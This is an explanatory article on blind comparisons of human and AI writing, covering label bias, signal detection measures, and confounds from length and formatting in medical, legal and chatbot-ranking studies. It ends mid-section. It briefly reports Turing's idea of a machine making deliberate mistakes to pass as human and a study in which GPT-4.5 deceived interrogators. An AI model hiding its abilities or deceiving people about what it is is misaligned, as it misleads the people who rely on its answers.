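# How removing surface cues changes blind comparisons of human and AI writing, poetry and conversation

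## What does a blind comparison of human and AI text measure?

In a blind comparison, judges read human and AI text without being told which is which. Researchers have run such comparisons with poems, legal advice, scientific titles and live conversation. In recent years the AI text has mostly come from large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. Judges have often done little better than guess, or have preferred the AI text. These results are hard to interpret because judges respond to a text's length, layout, typing errors and repeated phrases as well as its content. An experimenter can change those surface features and get a different result from the same AI.

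Surface cues were a concern before language models existed. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing described a game in which an interrogator questions two hidden players, one of them a machine, and has to say which is which. Turing wanted the answers written, "or better still, typewritten", so that tone of voice could not help the interrogator. He wanted to separate a person's physical capacities from their intellectual ones, and saw no reason to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions.

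Voice was thus the first surface cue to be removed. A surface cue is a feature of form that can reveal a text's origin or sway a judge, and that an experimenter can alter with little change to what the text says. Typing left other giveaways, such as speed and accuracy at arithmetic. In Turing's sample dialogue, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and then answers 105621, which is wrong by 100. A machine that added instantly and correctly would be easy to identify, so Turing expected a machine programmed for the game to make deliberate mistakes. An experimenter can therefore remove a giveaway from both players, or the machine can hide it by imitating a person.

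### Telling the texts apart, and liking one better

The Turing test is an identification test, in which the judge says which text or speaker is human. In a preference test, the judge says which text is better or more likeable, or rates each one, without necessarily being asked where the texts came from. Köbis and Mossink (2020) tested identification and preference separately for poetry in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*.

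*Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) tested both which legal advice people preferred and whether they could identify its source. Three UK lawyers and OpenAI's GPT-4o answered the same 18 questions on traffic, planning and property law. Fifty people who did not know the source rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer, on a scale of 1 to 9. GPT-4o's answers averaged 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. A second group of 78 people also preferred GPT-4o's answers, by 7.08 to 6.82. Another 110 people rated how likely each answer was to come from a lawyer or a machine. Given one answer of each kind, they would rate the lawyer's as more likely to come from a lawyer 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

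Differences in length and reading difficulty may have affected both results. The lawyers' answers averaged 170 words and GPT-4o's averaged 124. GPT-4o's answers also scored as harder to read, which some raters may have taken as a sign of expertise. Before the identification test, the researchers cut openings such as "As a lawyer" from three of GPT-4o's answers. They did not match the answers for length or difficulty because they thought this would make both kinds of advice less realistic.

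The reverse can happen too, though the example is weaker. In *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages*, a study of weight-loss coaching, readers judged 50% of the AI messages and 62.5% of the human messages to be written by people. They still rated the human messages as slightly more helpful.

Identification and preference tests can give different results. To identify a text's origin, a judge must perceive a difference and have a correct belief about what it means, whereas preferring a text requires only a difference the judge cares about. If nobody could perceive a difference, preferences would split evenly. A steady preference in either direction is therefore evidence of a perceptible difference, even when the same judges cannot say which text is the machine's.

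### Why nobody tells the judges

Two Princeton researchers measured how authorship labels affect a preference test. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote its own versions of 30 pieces from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), a book that retells one trivial incident on a Paris bus in 99 styles. Then 556 people and 13 AI models chose whether Queneau's version (in English translation) or GPT-4's fitted the style better. Some judgments came with no labels, some with true labels and some with swapped labels, so that GPT-4's text carried Queneau's name.

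With no labels, people chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time. Its share was 13.7 percentage points higher with swapped labels than with true ones, although the texts had not changed. For AI judges, the difference was 34.3 points. In a second study, where 14 models judged versions by 14 models, the judges chose the AI text 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% under a true label and 65.7% when the label credited it to a human. The difference could be much larger for single exercises. With a Cockney version of the story, AI judges picked GPT-4's text 9 times out of 39 under its true label and 35 out of 39 under the false one. The pattern returned in follow-up experiments with neutral labels, although Queneau's fame could explain part of the effect here.

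Labels swayed people less when they could check the text against a rule. One exercise bans the letter e, and GPT-4's attempt used it nine times. Human readers chose that attempt 12 times in 31 when they knew a machine had written it, and 6 times in 33 when the label credited a human. Those groups are small, but the human label did not make readers more likely to choose a text with a visible fault.

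Bias against AI also appears outside literary pastiche. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* summarises 16 experiments that Justin Berg, Manav Raj and Rob Seamans ran with 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024. Readers rated the same piece of creative writing 6.2% lower on average when told that AI was involved in writing it. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, humanising the AI and presenting the work as a collaboration, but none of these reliably reduced the bias.

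A labelled comparison therefore measures both the texts and readers' opinion of AI. Blinding removes the effect of that opinion only if nothing in the text reveals its origin. A reader who takes a stock phrase as a sign of AI may still mark the text down for it. This is a concern for the legal advice comparison, because readers could partly tell the sources apart. When a separate group saw the true labels, GPT-4o's lead shrank to almost nothing (7.42 versus 7.30), though the statistical evidence that the labels caused the change is weak.

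### The two effects of a surface cue

A surface cue can reveal whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and it can change how much readers like the text. Typos do both. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) compared people's answers to questions about short stories with answers from GPT-4 and GPT-5, and found that typos marked a text as human. Typos also make writing look worse to readers. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, readers rated the quality of ten pairs of human and AI texts. They saw no difference in six pairs and favoured the AI text in three, where the human text was informal, with noticeable typos and incomplete sentences.

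Other cues mainly affect either readers' guesses about who wrote a text or how much they like it. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, dense punctuation was among the features that separated GPT-5's answers from human ones, and a reader could notice it without liking the answer any more or less. A clear layout may please a reader who doesn't know that it is typical of AI text.

Suppose a judge's liking for a text is the sum of the effect of its content and the effect of the cue. The AI's win rate in a preference test, meaning the share of pairings in which judges choose its text, then depends on the difference between the sums for the AI and human texts. Three predictions follow about what removing the cue should do.

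- If the AI's text has a cue that pleases, removing it lowers the AI's win rate.
- If the AI's text has a cue that displeases, removing it raises the win rate.
- If a cue reveals origin, removing it moves identification towards 50%, the level of pure guessing.

Human text has cues too, and for those the first two predictions are reversed. Correcting a person's typos, for example, should make the AI win less often. Removing a cue that is equally common in both texts should change little, because its effects cancel out. These predictions assume that the rewriting doesn't change the content. Each experiment needs to check this, because shortening a text or turning a list into prose can easily drop or blur a point.

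### Chance, win rate and odds

When a judge sees one human and one AI text side by side, guessing is right 50% of the time, which is what "chance" usually means. But if judges see texts one at a time and 80% of the texts are by an AI, a judge who answers "AI" every time is right 80% of the time without distinguishing AI texts from human ones.

Win rate also works for identification tests, where it is the share of pairings in which the judge picks the AI as the human. Jones and Bergen (2025) point out in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that it is then the complement of the judges' accuracy, so if the AI wins 30% of the time, the judges are right 70% of the time. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of a correct identification after five minutes, which is a win rate of at least 30% for the machine.

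Many papers report odds instead. In *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?*, 21 raters made 1,049 choices between a human title and an AI title for the same article, and they chose the AI title 61.8% of the time. The odds of choosing the AI title were 61.8 to 38.2, or about 1.6 to 1. The published figure of 1.7 comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between raters.

An odds ratio divides the odds under one condition by the odds under another. In the 14-model study of Queneau's styles, a 65.7% win rate under a false human label gives odds of 1.92, and a 39.9% win rate under a true label gives odds of 0.66, so the odds ratio is about 2.9. The win rate itself was only about 1.6 times as high under the false label, not nearly three times. An odds ratio above 1 is always larger than the ratio of the win rates, and the gap widens as win rates rise.

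All of these figures are subject to sampling error. With 50 independent choices, a judge who only guesses will usually score between 36% and 64%. With about a thousand, the range narrows to roughly 47% to 53%, so 61.8% is well above chance. A result close to 50% in a small experiment is little evidence either way. Even in a large experiment, a researcher who wants to claim that there is no difference needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance.

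### Sensitivity and response bias

Percentages are also harder to interpret when judges see texts one at a time. A judge who calls nearly everything "AI" will catch most of the AI texts but mislabel most of the human ones, while a judge who calls nearly everything "human" will do the opposite. Their scores may differ or agree for reasons unrelated to how well they can tell AI and human texts apart.

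Signal detection theory is a framework for decisions under uncertainty (Wixted, 2026, *Signal Detection Theory*). For blind comparisons, we can assume that each text gives the judge an impression of how machine-like it is. AI texts seem more machine-like on average, but impressions vary within both kinds of text, and the two ranges overlap. The judge sets a threshold and answers "AI" whenever the impression exceeds it. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions of the two kinds of text, in units of the spread of those impressions. A d′ of 0 means that the judge cannot tell them apart. Response bias is the position of the threshold, which a judge can move without changing sensitivity.

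Two numbers are enough to calculate both. H, the hit rate, is the share of AI texts that the judge calls "AI". F, the false-alarm rate, is the share of human texts that the judge calls "AI". Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The bias measure c is 0 for a judge who favours neither answer and negative for one who favours "AI".

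A judge who calls 70% of AI texts and 40% of human texts "AI" has a d′ of about 0.78, since z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.40) is −0.25. The bias c is −0.14, a slight tendency to answer "AI". With equal numbers of each kind of text, accuracy is 0.5 + (H − F)/2, a formula given in the University of Birmingham's *Signal Detection Theory*, so this judge is right 65% of the time. The table compares this judge with two others.

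| Judge | Calls AI texts "AI" (H) | Calls human texts "AI" (F) | Accuracy, one text at a time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 70% | 40% | 65% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Suspicious | 94% | 78% | 58% | 0.78 | −1.16 |
| Backwards | 40% | 70% | 35% | −0.78 | −0.14 |

The balanced judge and the suspicious judge distinguish human from AI text equally well. The seven-point difference in their accuracy comes entirely from the suspicious judge's threshold.

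Side-by-side pairs mostly avoid the problem, because the judge only has to say which text seems more machine-like and needs no threshold. The judge's impressions of both texts vary, however, so the difference between them has √2 times the spread of either one, and the expected accuracy is the share of the bell curve below d′/√2. For a d′ of 0.78, that is 71%, whereas the same judge would score 65% on the same texts shown one at a time. Percentages from different designs are therefore not directly comparable. Turing's 70% corresponds to a d′ of 0.74 in the paired design.

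*Represented but misread* (2026), which tests language models as judges, uses this relation in reverse to convert a ranking score into sensitivity. By that formula, the 59% score for legal advice corresponds to a d′ of roughly 0.3, so readers could tell the human and AI texts apart only slightly.

Response bias is sometimes justified, because a judge who knows that most of the texts come from an AI should lower the threshold for calling a text AI-written. *Represented but misread* uses this as a check. Its prompts state that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts are AI-written, which should shift a judge's threshold without changing sensitivity.

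Sensitivity also helps predict how much accuracy falls when a revealing cue is removed. If two independent cues each give a judge a d′ of 0.78 and the judge combines them perfectly, the combined d′ is the square root of the sum of the two squared values, or 1.10, and accuracy in pairs is 78%. Removing one cue lowers accuracy to 71%. Accuracy falls to 50% only when no usable cues remain, so a cue can be important even if removing it lowers accuracy only modestly.

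The value of d′ depends on both the judge and the texts. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, human judges comparing GPT-5's answers with human ones had a d′ of 0.77 when they had to find the AI's answer and 0.27 when they had to find the human one. GPT-5, judging the same kind of pairs, scored above 2 on both tasks, so the texts differed a good deal in ways most people missed.

### When accuracy falls well below 50%

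In a blind comparison, guessing produces a score near 50%, while a score well below that, such as 27%, suggests that judges can tell human from machine but mislabel them. Writers often treat both scores as proof that judges cannot tell the difference. Forensic psychologists use the difference between guessing and scoring below chance to catch people who fake a disability. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) describes tests in which the examinee chooses many times between a right and a wrong answer. People with a real impairment guess and score near chance, while people who pretend tend to avoid the right answer and score below it. *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) reports a theft suspect who had to say which of two small sets of coins was worth more, and chose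 the wrong set every time in more than ten trials. Guessing would produce ten wrong answers in a row about once in a thousand attempts, so he almost certainly knew which set was worth more.

The same arithmetic applies to judges of AI text, although they are not pretending. The backwards judge in the table has a d′ of −0.78 and separates the two kinds of text exactly as well as the balanced judge, but swaps the labels. Stanislaw and Todorov name two sources of a negative d′, sampling error and confusion over responses. When accuracy is far below 50% over hundreds of judgments, sampling error can be ruled out, so the judges must be consistently mistaken about which features belong to human text and which to AI text.

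Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers, one written by a person and one by GPT-4. Its d′ was 0.79 when it had to pick the AI's answer and −1.11 when it had to pick the human's. GPT-4's own answers were longer than people's, and as a judge it tended to choose the longer answer under either instruction, which was right for the first question and wrong for the second. The answers were no less distinguishable when the question changed.

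The same reading applies to Jones and Bergen's study, in which interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of conversations. Reversing every verdict would have identified the human 73% of the time, which no rule could have done if the two speakers had been truly indistinguishable. GPT-4.5 did deceive people, which is arguably more impressive than a tie, but the conversations differed in ways that people noticed and misread. A milder case is *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). Its readers took AI poems for human more often than they did the human ones, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) gives their accuracy as 46.6%.

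An average of 50% can hide judges who read a cue backwards. If ten judges read a cue correctly and score 70%, and ten others read it backwards and score 30%, the group averages 50%, the same as if none of the twenty had noticed the cue. Only individual scores can distinguish these cases, and they are noisy when each judge reads few texts. In the legal experiment, each reader judged 18 answers, and individual scores spread widely around the 59% average. Some of that spread must be luck, and with so few answers per reader, there is no sure way to identify those who read the cue backwards.

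## What changes when length and formatting are made equal?

Length is the easiest surface cue to measure, and it differed fourfold between the human and AI replies in a comparison that several later studies built on. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where physicians volunteer answers to strangers. They put each question to ChatGPT, which was then three weeks old and ran on GPT-3.5. Three health professionals read each question with the physician's and the chatbot's replies, in random order and without names, and chose the better reply. They preferred the chatbot's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations.

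The chatbot's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52. The middle half of the physicians' replies ran from 17 to 62 words, and the middle half of the chatbot's from 168 to 245. The researchers had removed phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence", but a reader who knew that chatbots write at length could still have sorted most pairs by length alone. The evaluators were also co-authors of the study, so they knew that each pair contained a chatbot's reply.

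Some of the extra words in the chatbot's replies gave medical advice. One patient had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. The physician replied in a few lines that the patient would probably be fine, that chemicals in the eye should be flushed out, and that a poison helpline could advise. The chatbot's three paragraphs also explained how to rinse the eye, for at least 15 minutes, and which symptoms needed a doctor. All three evaluators preferred the chatbot's reply. Cutting it to the physician's length would have removed advice as well as sympathy. Longer replies did not always win. When another patient had been coughing for weeks, the physician suggested that it might be mild asthma and proposed trying an inhaler, while the chatbot listed general home remedies. Two of the three evaluators preferred the physician's reply.

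Ayers and colleagues checked the effect of length by looking only at the longer physician replies. Evaluators preferred the chatbot in 71.4% of evaluations when the physician's reply was above the median length, and in 62.0% when it was among the longest quarter. The odds in the chatbot's favour fell from about 3.7 to 1 across all replies to about 1.6 to 1 in the longest quarter. But that quarter began at only about 62 words, so many of these replies were still far shorter than the chatbot's, and the check cannot show what would happen at equal length. The fall may also not be due to length alone, because physicians who wrote more may have taken more care over the case. The researchers warned that evaluators could have mistaken length for empathy.

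In a larger replication published in December 2025, *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) had 1,454 American adults rate replies to 65 of the original questions. Each participant read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated the reply from 1 to 5. The chatbot's replies averaged 3.25 for empathy and the physicians' 2.60. The researchers told every participant that a physician or a chatbot had written the reply, often falsely, so the comparison was not blind. Participants rated the chatbot's replies higher under either label, and they rated any reply higher if they believed a physician had written it.

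The replication addresses the concern that the three clinicians, who were also co-authors, might have had unusual tastes. But it reused the same replies, so the difference in length remained. Ruben and colleagues also had eleven assistants, who did not know that the study concerned AI, score the replies for 13 features on a three-point scale. The largest difference was in how hurried the replies seemed, where the physicians scored 2.42 and the chatbot 1.11. The assistants also found the chatbot's replies more structured, at 2.04 against 1.29. Readers may therefore take a short reply as a sign that the writer did not care, whatever the reply contains.

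### Telling the AI to write less

The simplest way to match length is to tell the chatbot how long its reply should be. For *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media* (2024), Chen, Parsa and colleagues collected 200 cancer questions from the same forum and told three chatbots to keep their replies to 125 words, the average length of the physicians' replies. Six cancer specialists, three per reply, then rated the replies from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

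| Source of the reply | Mean words | Quality | Empathy | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 125 | 3.00 | 2.43 | 3.07 |
| GPT-3.5 | 136 | 3.25 | 3.17 | 3.42 |
| GPT-4 | 140 | 3.52 | 3.28 | 3.77 |
| Claude | 198 | 3.56 | 3.62 | 3.79 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 roughly kept to the requested length. Anthropic's chatbot Claude exceeded it by more than half, which Chen and colleagues name as a possible confounder. All three scored above the physicians on every measure in the table, so a chatbot did not need to write four times as much as a physician to get higher ratings. Claude wrote 58 more words than GPT-4 on average but received nearly the same rating for quality. It scored 0.34 higher than GPT-4 for empathy, which may reflect the extra length or a difference between the models.

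The replies were matched less closely in length than the averages suggest. The confidence interval around the physicians' mean length was more than five times as wide as GPT-3.5's and more than eleven times as wide as GPT-4's, so the physicians' replies must have varied in length more than the chatbots' by about the same multiples. The chatbots wrote nearly the same amount every time. On a forum, a few long replies usually pull the mean above the length of a typical reply. If that happened here, a chatbot that wrote about 136 words each time still wrote more than the physician on most questions. Limiting each chatbot reply to the length of the physician's reply to the same question would have avoided this.

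The instruction also left other cues in place. The physicians wrote informally, with uneven grammar and spelling, and Chen and colleagues suspect that this lowered their readability scores. The specialists also rated GPT-4 and Claude higher on medical accuracy, at about 3.6 compared with 3.2 for the physicians. The chatbots may have been more accurate, or their polished replies may have seemed more accurate than they were.

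Length may matter most when replies are very short. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 30 members of the public rated their satisfaction with replies to 59 real patient messages. The AI's replies scored 3.96 out of 5 and averaged 1,471 characters, while the clinicians' scored 3.05 and averaged 254. Among the clinicians' replies, each additional standard deviation of length went with a rise in satisfaction of 0.23 standard deviations. Among the AI's replies, the figure was 0.10, which could be due to chance. This pattern fits a benefit that levels off once a reply is long enough. The internal medicine results fit less well, because clinicians there wrote the shortest replies, averaging 146 characters, yet their longer replies earned no higher satisfaction than their shorter ones.

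In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, a study of questions about weight-loss surgery, patients rated the length of replies from 1 (far too short) to 5 (far too long), with 3 as ideal. They gave the physicians' replies 2.4 and the AI's 3.4. Shortening the AI's text to match such physicians may therefore hold both sides to a length that readers find too short, and may hide a difference in how well each side uses more space. People do not always prefer the longer text. In the legal advice experiment, they preferred GPT-4o's answers, although these were about a quarter shorter than the lawyers'.

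Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, reviewed ten studies and pooled the four with comparable empathy ratings. The AI's replies scored 1.02 standard deviations higher than the physicians' (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60). Results varied widely between studies, and in one, on inflammatory bowel disease, ChatGPT and the specialists scored almost the same. Richter and colleagues note that AI replies were generally longer but do not adjust for this, so the pooled difference includes any effect length had. Adding more studies with the same imbalance would make the estimate more precise but would not remove that effect.

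### Adjusting for length and formatting after the vote

An experimenter can also leave the texts unchanged, estimate the effect of length from a large number of comparisons, and subtract it. This method is well documented for Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. Researchers can use these votes to measure how much length and formatting sway readers, but not to compare AI with people, because both answers come from AI.

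LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) sets out the calculation. For models A and B:

P(A beats B) = σ(a − b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models. Each x is a difference in style between the two answers, such as length, and each w is its weight. The logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), turns any number into a probability, and 0 into 50%. A computer finds the strengths and weights that together best fit all the votes.

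Suppose the two models are equally strong, so a − b is 0, and A's answer is longer than B's by enough to make the length term 0.4. A's chance of winning is then 1/(1 + 0.67), or about 60%. If B were stronger by 0.4, the two terms would cancel and the votes would split evenly, even though B's answers were better apart from style. The adjusted ranking uses only a and b, which amounts to predicting the votes as if the answers were alike in style.

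LMSYS measured the difference in length between two answers as a share of their total length, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). A gap of 20 tokens is therefore 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS then put length and three kinds of formatting on a common scale. The weight for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong, a one-unit advantage in length raises the win rate from 50% to about 56%, while a one-unit advantage in any of the three kinds of formatting raises it to less than 51%.

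Lists had a larger weight, 0.111, when LMSYS left length out of the calculation. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for length. An experiment that removes formatting but leaves length unequal may therefore miss the larger effect of length.

The adjustment changed some models' rankings considerably. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, dropped from 6th place to 11th, and Grok-2 mini, a small model from Elon Musk's xAI, dropped from 6th to 18th. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th, and its Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th. A version of GPT-4o stayed first. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

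Tone had little additional effect on which answers people preferred. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) used an AI model to sort each chatbot's answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Once the calculation included model strength, answer length and formatting, the weight for a very positive tone was 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. Emoji had almost no weight. Most of the advantage of very positive answers therefore probably came from other differences between the answers. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick still fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

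Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar pattern in votes from another service, where users compared replies during ordinary conversations with a chatbot. A reply 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. After Scale AI adjusted for length, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 1st to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th. Users also favoured replies that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the delay as a sign of careful thought, and equalising only the texts would not remove that cue.

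AI judges also favor longer answers. In AlpacaEval, a benchmark from 2023, an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced an adjustment that predicts which answer the judge would prefer if both were the same length. The adjustment raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which is based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

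Statistical adjustment, unlike rewriting the texts, attributes to length the effects of everything that goes along with it, including substance. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that is both longer and better because it explains its reasoning step by step. Adjusting for length may take away credit that such an answer deserves. The bleach reply, with its extra instructions, is a similar case. LMSYS describes its analysis as observational and planned randomised trials that would deliberately vary length and formatting.

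Separating length from strength is harder when one side is a person. The same equation works with a physician in place of model B, but it can separate the two only if the physician wrote more in some pairs. In Ayers and colleagues' data, the chatbot wrote more in nearly every pair, so attributing its wins to length would fit the votes about as well as attributing them to quality. In Chatbot Arena, the votes can separate length from quality because each model is compared with many others, some wordier and some terser.

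### Formatting that pleases and formatting that spoils

Formatting may still matter in some comparisons, despite Arena's small weights for it. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found that human evaluators, and the AI models that imitate their preferences, had strong biases towards lists, links, bold text and emoji. The imitating models also favoured longer answers even when the quality was equal or lower. These findings fit with Arena's if much of the appeal of formatting overlaps with that of length, or if formatting matters a lot for some questions and not for others, which an average over millions of varied questions could hide.

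In *Style Over Substance* (2025), judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. Judges can easily see that an answer is short or ungrammatical, but spotting a factual error takes knowledge or checking. Making the texts equal in length and grammar would remove these visible differences, but it would not make judges better at finding factual errors.

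The effect of formatting is clearest where the AI must produce a finished document. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared seven AI models with experienced professionals on 220 tasks from 44 occupations, with work that included reports, slides and spreadsheets. Other professionals in the same occupation compared the work without being told who had made it. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human work in 47.6% of comparisons. It did particularly well on layout and appearance and led on PDFs, slides and spreadsheets. OpenAI's GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy and led on plain text. When its work lost to the professionals', the main reason was formatting errors.

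The researchers then tried to remove those errors with a prompt that told GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them, avoid unusual characters, check its work for correctness and avoid wordiness. The prompt eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, and it cut the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. These errors were a surface cue that readers disliked, so reducing them helped the AI. On Chatbot Arena, readers liked longer answers, and adjusting for length lowered the rankings of wordy models.

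The 5-point gain is an uncertain measure of the effect of formatting. The prompt also covered correctness, so some of the gain may have come from better content. But nearly two-thirds of the PowerPoint files still had glaring errors, and fixing them all might have produced a larger gain. Formatting is also part of the job in this kind of work. A client can reasonably complain about slides with text running off the edge, so an experiment that removed every difference in layout would remove part of what the professionals had to judge.

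Patwardhan and colleagues deliberately left the style of the work unchanged, and they acknowledge that this weakened the blinding. They removed the models' names from the files, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A professional who recognised these patterns may have known which work came from an AI.

### Why short texts hide differences

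Tests that match passage lengths can still differ in how much evidence they give the judge. Two 500-word passages provide much more than two 35-word passages, and this difference matters most for identification tests.

Suppose each sentence gives the judge independent evidence about who wrote the text, with a d′ of 0.2. A judge who saw one sentence by a person and one by an AI would then pick correctly only 56% of the time. Because the cues are independent, the combined d′ after n sentences is 0.2 × √n, which gives these expected scores for choosing between two texts.

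| Sentences in each text | Combined d′ | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 56% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 61% |
| 9 | 0.6 | 66% |
| 25 | 1.0 | 76% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 92% |

The AI and the judge are the same in every row, and only the length of the texts differs. A researcher who used two-sentence extracts would expect a score of about 58%. With 100 judgments, guessing usually produces between 40% and 60%, so the researcher would probably conclude that judges could not tell the texts apart. One who used 25 sentences would probably conclude that they could.

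Sentences in a real text are not fully independent, which slows the gain. If an AI overuses a phrase, the fifth use is weaker evidence than the first. Suppose a judge's impressions of any two sentences in a text have a correlation of 0.1. The combined d′ after 25 sentences is then about 0.54 instead of 1.0, and accuracy is 65% instead of 76%. At that correlation, accuracy never exceeds about 67%, however long the text. But length can also help more than this, because some evidence exists only in longer texts. A story that contradicts itself on its second page, or an essay that repeats its argument, looks normal in any single paragraph.

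A preference test has the same problem when the texts are short. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, studied diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in repeated steps instead of adding one word after another. Nine raters compared pairs of anonymous 35-word openings, drawn from twelve diffusion and similar generators and from real web pages. They chose the more fluent, natural and coherent opening or skipped the pair. From 300 choices, the researchers calculated chess-style ratings. Two generators, ELF-M and Plaid, scored 1,628 and 1,594, above the real text at 1,555.

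A 73-point gap corresponds to an expected win rate of about 60% for ELF-M against real text. Each source took part in only 41 to 49 comparisons, which is too few to establish that advantage, because a source that raters liked exactly as much as its rivals would usually win between 35% and 65% of them. Franca and Tong therefore treat the ratings as broad tiers. The result still shows how poorly a 35-word test separates model text from real text, since these were research models whose longer samples contain obvious nonsense.

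Four AI judges read the same generators' full samples, about 1,000 tokens each, and all four rated the real text highest. The most decisive judge, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, rated real text 527 points above the best generator, equivalent to winning about 95% of their pairings. Both the judges and the length changed between the two tests, so the difference can't be attributed to length alone. Franca and Tong caution that short openings show fluency and grammar but not whether a text stays coherent or develops its theme. For example, the first 35 words of an ELF-M sample about fires read much like a local news story, apart from the invented word "Freshchildren". That opening ends just before a statement that several people "were injured in the fires and were not arrested".

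## What changes when both texts are rewritten in one style?

Texts matched for length and layout still keep each writer's tone and word choice. Normalisation removes these too, by rewriting every text in a comparison into one common style. The researcher first writes a template that sets which parts each text must have and how detailed they should be. A language model or human editor then rewrites all the texts to fit it, and somebody checks each rewrite against its original for lost or added content. Finally, judges try to identify the source of each rewritten text, because the comparison is not blind if they still can.

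Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, took all four steps. They recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Each researcher chose one of seven topics and wrote a proposal for a new way of prompting language models. For each of these proposals, an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, wrote one on the same topic. The system generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, discarded near-duplicates, expanded the rest and ranked them in a tournament that the model judged. Si also chose a second set of 49 AI proposals by hand from the system's output.

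People and AI wrote proposals using the same seven-part template, which ran from a title to a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote the proposals. The researchers told it to change only wording and formatting, replace informal phrases with the template's vocabulary, and keep every example and method name. Two other instructions changed content. The model had to update any mention of Claude or Llama to the latest version and delete citations given only as numbers, which could remove credit to earlier work. The first author checked each rewritten human proposal for lost content. Experts who then tried to tell AI proposals from human ones were right 50% of the time.

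That last test was small, as Si and colleagues say, so it is weak evidence that the sources were indistinguishable. With 20 choices, for example, judges with a true accuracy of 60% would score 50% or lower about a quarter of the time. The first author was also not a neutral checker, since the researchers disclose that he had expected the AI to do better than people.

Seventy-nine reviewers then wrote 298 reviews, scoring each proposal from 1 to 10. The AI's own top-ranked proposals averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84, a gap of a little under half a standard deviation. Hand-picked AI proposals averaged 5.81. Human proposals scored slightly higher than the AI's top-ranked ones for feasibility (6.61 against 6.34) and slightly lower overall (4.68 against 4.85), but neither difference was statistically significant.

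Rewriting left the proposals unequal in length. The AI's averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902, and the rewriter could not close this gap because it was not allowed to add or drop detail. Reviewers may have mistaken the extra detail for originality. But a general preference for longer proposals would probably have raised the AI's overall scores too, and those scores barely differed from the human ones.

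### What the reviewers of short proposals missed

The reviewers had to guess whether each proposed idea would work. The template required every proposal to include an example in which the new method succeeded, and at that stage all of these examples were imaginary. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested the ideas by having 43 researchers carry out 19 of the human ones and 24 of the AI ones. The researchers did not know the source of the idea they received. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers judged the papers blind.

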